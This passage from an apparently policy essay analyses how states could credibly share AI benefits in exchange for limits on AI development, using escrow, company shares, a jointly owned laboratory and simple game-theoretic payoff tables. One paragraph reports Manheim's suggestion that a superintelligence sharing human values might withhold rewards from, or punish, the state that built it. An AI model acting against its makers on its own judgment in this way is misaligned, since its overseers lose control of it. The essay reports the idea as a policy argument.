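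Finally, advanced AI might make a country too powerful to punish for breaking its promise to share benefits. A mining company could also refuse to pay a royalty, but its metals would not make its home country that powerful. The danger is much greater if the laggard stops while the leader continues, because the leader could then grow strong enough to ignore its promise. If both stop at the same point, the leader is much less likely to escape its obligations, though it still could by cheating. A laggard should therefore demand a much larger payment for stopping alone.

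Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests an unusual way to deter states from building superintelligence in breach of an agreement. If people had widely condemned such a breach beforehand, a system that shared human values might withhold rewards from the state that built it, or even punish that state. Manheim argues that a system built to care only about its orders would be too untrustworthy to serve its makers well, so they would be foolish to build it. The proposal would take little effort, but a finance minister could hardly count on it when estimating the chance that promised benefits would be paid.

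### Making the promise believable

Paying in advance would solve the laggard's problem but create one for the leader. In the two-state example, the laggard would accept 10 in cash, but once it had the money, it could race anyway and expect another 10. Donors to Ecuador's oil initiative faced the same risk. Advance payment therefore works best in small amounts, or where inspectors can quickly detect a restarted programme and the leader can respond.

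Escrow protects both sides because a third party holds the money until both have met their obligations. The custodian would release an instalment after each successful inspection. If escrow raised the laggard's confidence that it would be paid from 25% to 80%, the promise it needed would fall from 40 to 12.5, and the leader would keep 67.5. This could work for money that a government can set aside from its budget, but it cannot secure a percentage of AI profits that do not exist yet. The leader might also be able to pressure the custodian's government into freezing the account.

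Shares in AI companies would give a country a claim on future profits that it could sell immediately. A 1% stake in a company worth $1 trillion would be worth $10 billion on the day of signing, and the country would not have to rely on the company to pay in 2040. But the company's home government could tax the dividends heavily or take the shares. Stricter limits would also reduce the value of the stake, so governments that had accepted shares in exchange for limits would have a financial reason to oppose further ones.

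Computing power on the recipient's territory would be harder for the leader to take back but, like shared training methods, it would also help the recipient race. Suppose a new data centre raised the laggard's chance of winning from 30% to 40%. Racing would then be worth 20 to the laggard and 40 to the leader. The deal would survive only if the laggard were at least 50% confident of receiving its share, compared with 33% before. The data centre would therefore have to raise the laggard's confidence enough to offset the greater appeal of racing. Hardware that blocked large training runs would reduce that appeal, but the recipient would gain little security if the leader could also switch the chips off remotely.

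Small, alternating steps would limit what either side could lose at once. If the two countries divided their exchange into ten equal stages, a side that was cheated would lose about a tenth of the deal. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States take an early step of this kind by using its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. Leicht and Singer caution that the science of verification is still young, and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible. Stages would give little protection if a single training run could decide the race. Negotiators would also have to avoid the mistake they made with North Korea, which was to leave most of the deal's value, the reactors, until the end.

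Trade exclusion makes refusal less attractive and requires less trust. If losing access to chips cut the laggard's chance of winning from 30% to 20%, racing would be worth nothing to it, and almost any share would be enough to persuade it. But the leader would expect 60 from racing, up from 50, so it would have less reason to accept a limit. A leader that can cripple its rival's programme may prefer to do that and continue alone. Exclusion would also fail against a country that made its own chips, and the smuggling through Malaysia suggests it would only partly work against others.

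Because nobody can yet estimate AI's returns, members could renegotiate payments every three years, as the ozone treaty's members do. The rule for what happens if they cannot agree matters most. If payments stopped while the limit continued, the payers would gain by stalling. Letting the limit lapse would protect recipients, but everyone would lose the safety it provides. A reasonable compromise would keep both the limit and the previous payments in force while talks continued. The payers would need to deposit the money beforehand, because otherwise they could ignore that rule too.

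These measures work best together and on a modest scale. Yearly payments held in escrow, backed by inspections and chip controls, could probably persuade a supplier or a country with a small AI programme to accept limits. They are much less likely to persuade China, because the payments would have to remain secure even if the United States became far more powerful.

### What a joint laboratory would need

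States could jointly own an AI laboratory, which would give them a share in the source of the benefits instead of a promise of payment. The Enterprise offered the same thing but lacked capital, so an AI laboratory would need its money before other developers had to stop. The treaty could delay the cap until members have deposited, say, five years of the laboratory's budget, which would give frontier states that want the cap a reason to pay.

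The laboratory proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues would also need technology from the start. They expect its exclusive resources, reputation and funding to attract the world's best researchers. It would have an important advantage over the Enterprise because private companies could not legally compete with it, and a developer could not bypass it by finding a sponsor, as mining companies did. But the best models and most of the people who understand them are now inside private companies, so frontier states would have to make those companies hand over models or stop their most advanced work. That is a greater demand than the compulsory technology transfer that was one reason the United States rejected the seabed treaty in 1982.

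The laboratory might also go many years without a profitable product. Hausenloy and colleagues want it to begin by matching existing models with safer designs, and to stop building if it cannot show that those designs are safe. This is sensible for a safety project, but members would have to fund the laboratory regardless of its earnings and pay any promised share from another source. Otherwise, a hundred governments waiting for dividends would put pressure on its managers to declare a system safe.

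Unlike the Enterprise, the laboratory would need its own director, lawyers and auditors from its first day. It should be able to hire staff and sign contracts without a further political decision.

Control would matter at least as much as profit. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a possible host because of its expertise, stability and good relations with both frontier states. They also consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which would spread control but make secrets harder to protect. Researchers would sign strict confidentiality agreements, and the laboratory would vet its findings before sharing them, even with scientists from member countries. Most owners would therefore need inspectors they trusted inside the building, and a rule preventing any single country from removing the models or switching off the computers.

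Legal ownership would not stop a powerful member from seizing the laboratory. Spreading the chips, models and staff among several countries would make a seizure harder, but each additional site would also be another target for theft. The Enterprise did not face these risks because it was an idle mining company with nothing worth taking.

### When danger does most of the work

Advocates of AI limits can reply that a government that already fears the AI race would accept some of the sacrifice without compensation, so a promised share of benefits only has to make up for the rest. The MIRI team hopes both frontier states will come to fear the race.

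The two-state example supports this reply strongly. The table changes only the chance that a race ends in disaster.

| Chance of disaster | Value of racing to the laggard | Value of racing to the leader | Most the leader would pay | Confidence in payment the laggard needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100% |
| 8% | 14 | 54 | 26 | 54% |
| 10% | 10 | 50 | 30 | 33% |
| 12% | 6 | 46 | 34 | 18% |
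| 15% | 0 | 40 | 40 | None |

At a 5% risk, the deal works only if the laggard is certain it will receive its promised share of the benefits. At 15%, the laggard would accept a limit without any promised share. Greater danger makes a deal easier to reach because it reduces the share the laggard requires and increases the share the leader is willing to give.

A share could also make the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies the Windfall Clause to a race between companies that can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The winner's donation makes losing less bad, so companies have less reason to skip precautions.

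In their model, the leading company's safety depends on its lead and on how much its rival hates losing. If its lead equals 40% of the speed it could gain by dropping every precaution, and each company considers a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster, the winner avoids disaster with probability 0.4/0.5, or 80%. If the winner must donate 30% of the prize, and the companies consider the donation only a fifth as bad as a disaster, the effective dislike of losing drops from 0.5 to about 0.37. That is less than the lead of 0.4, so the leader can take every precaution. Its expected payoff rises from 0.80 to 0.94 despite the donation, and the loser's rises from 0.40 to 0.59.

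Bova and colleagues find that companies gain from joining the pledge more often when the competition is more dangerous, and that they seldom want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. To prevent free riding, the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs. These results are encouraging, but the pledge concerns donations by companies and does not stop anyone from developing AI. The model also assumes that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. They answer that companies have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit, but this does not guarantee that such ways exist.

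AI's returns could be so large that even a doubtful share would be worth a fortune, but a larger prize also makes racing more attractive. Suppose the prize in the two-state example were 1,000 and permitted AI earned the leader 800, while a disaster still meant a loss of 200 for each side. Racing would be worth 280 to the laggard and 680 to the leader. The leader would pay at most 120 for a limit, so no share could satisfy both, even if payment were guaranteed. A larger prize helps only if a limit preserves more of it or if the losses from a disaster grow with it.

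The argument from shared danger also requires both governments to believe in the danger. If the leader puts the chance of disaster at 10% but the laggard puts it at 5%, the laggard must be at least 67% sure of payment before a deal is possible. Good evidence of the danger could then do more to secure a deal than a larger promised share. A laggard that is 40% sure of payment would demand a promise of 50 if it put the chance of disaster at 5%, but only 25 if it raised that estimate to 10%.

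China is unlikely to accept such evidence from American companies alone, given its response to Amodei. Leicht and Singer think China's position may change as Chinese companies see more signs of potentially catastrophic risk in their own models.
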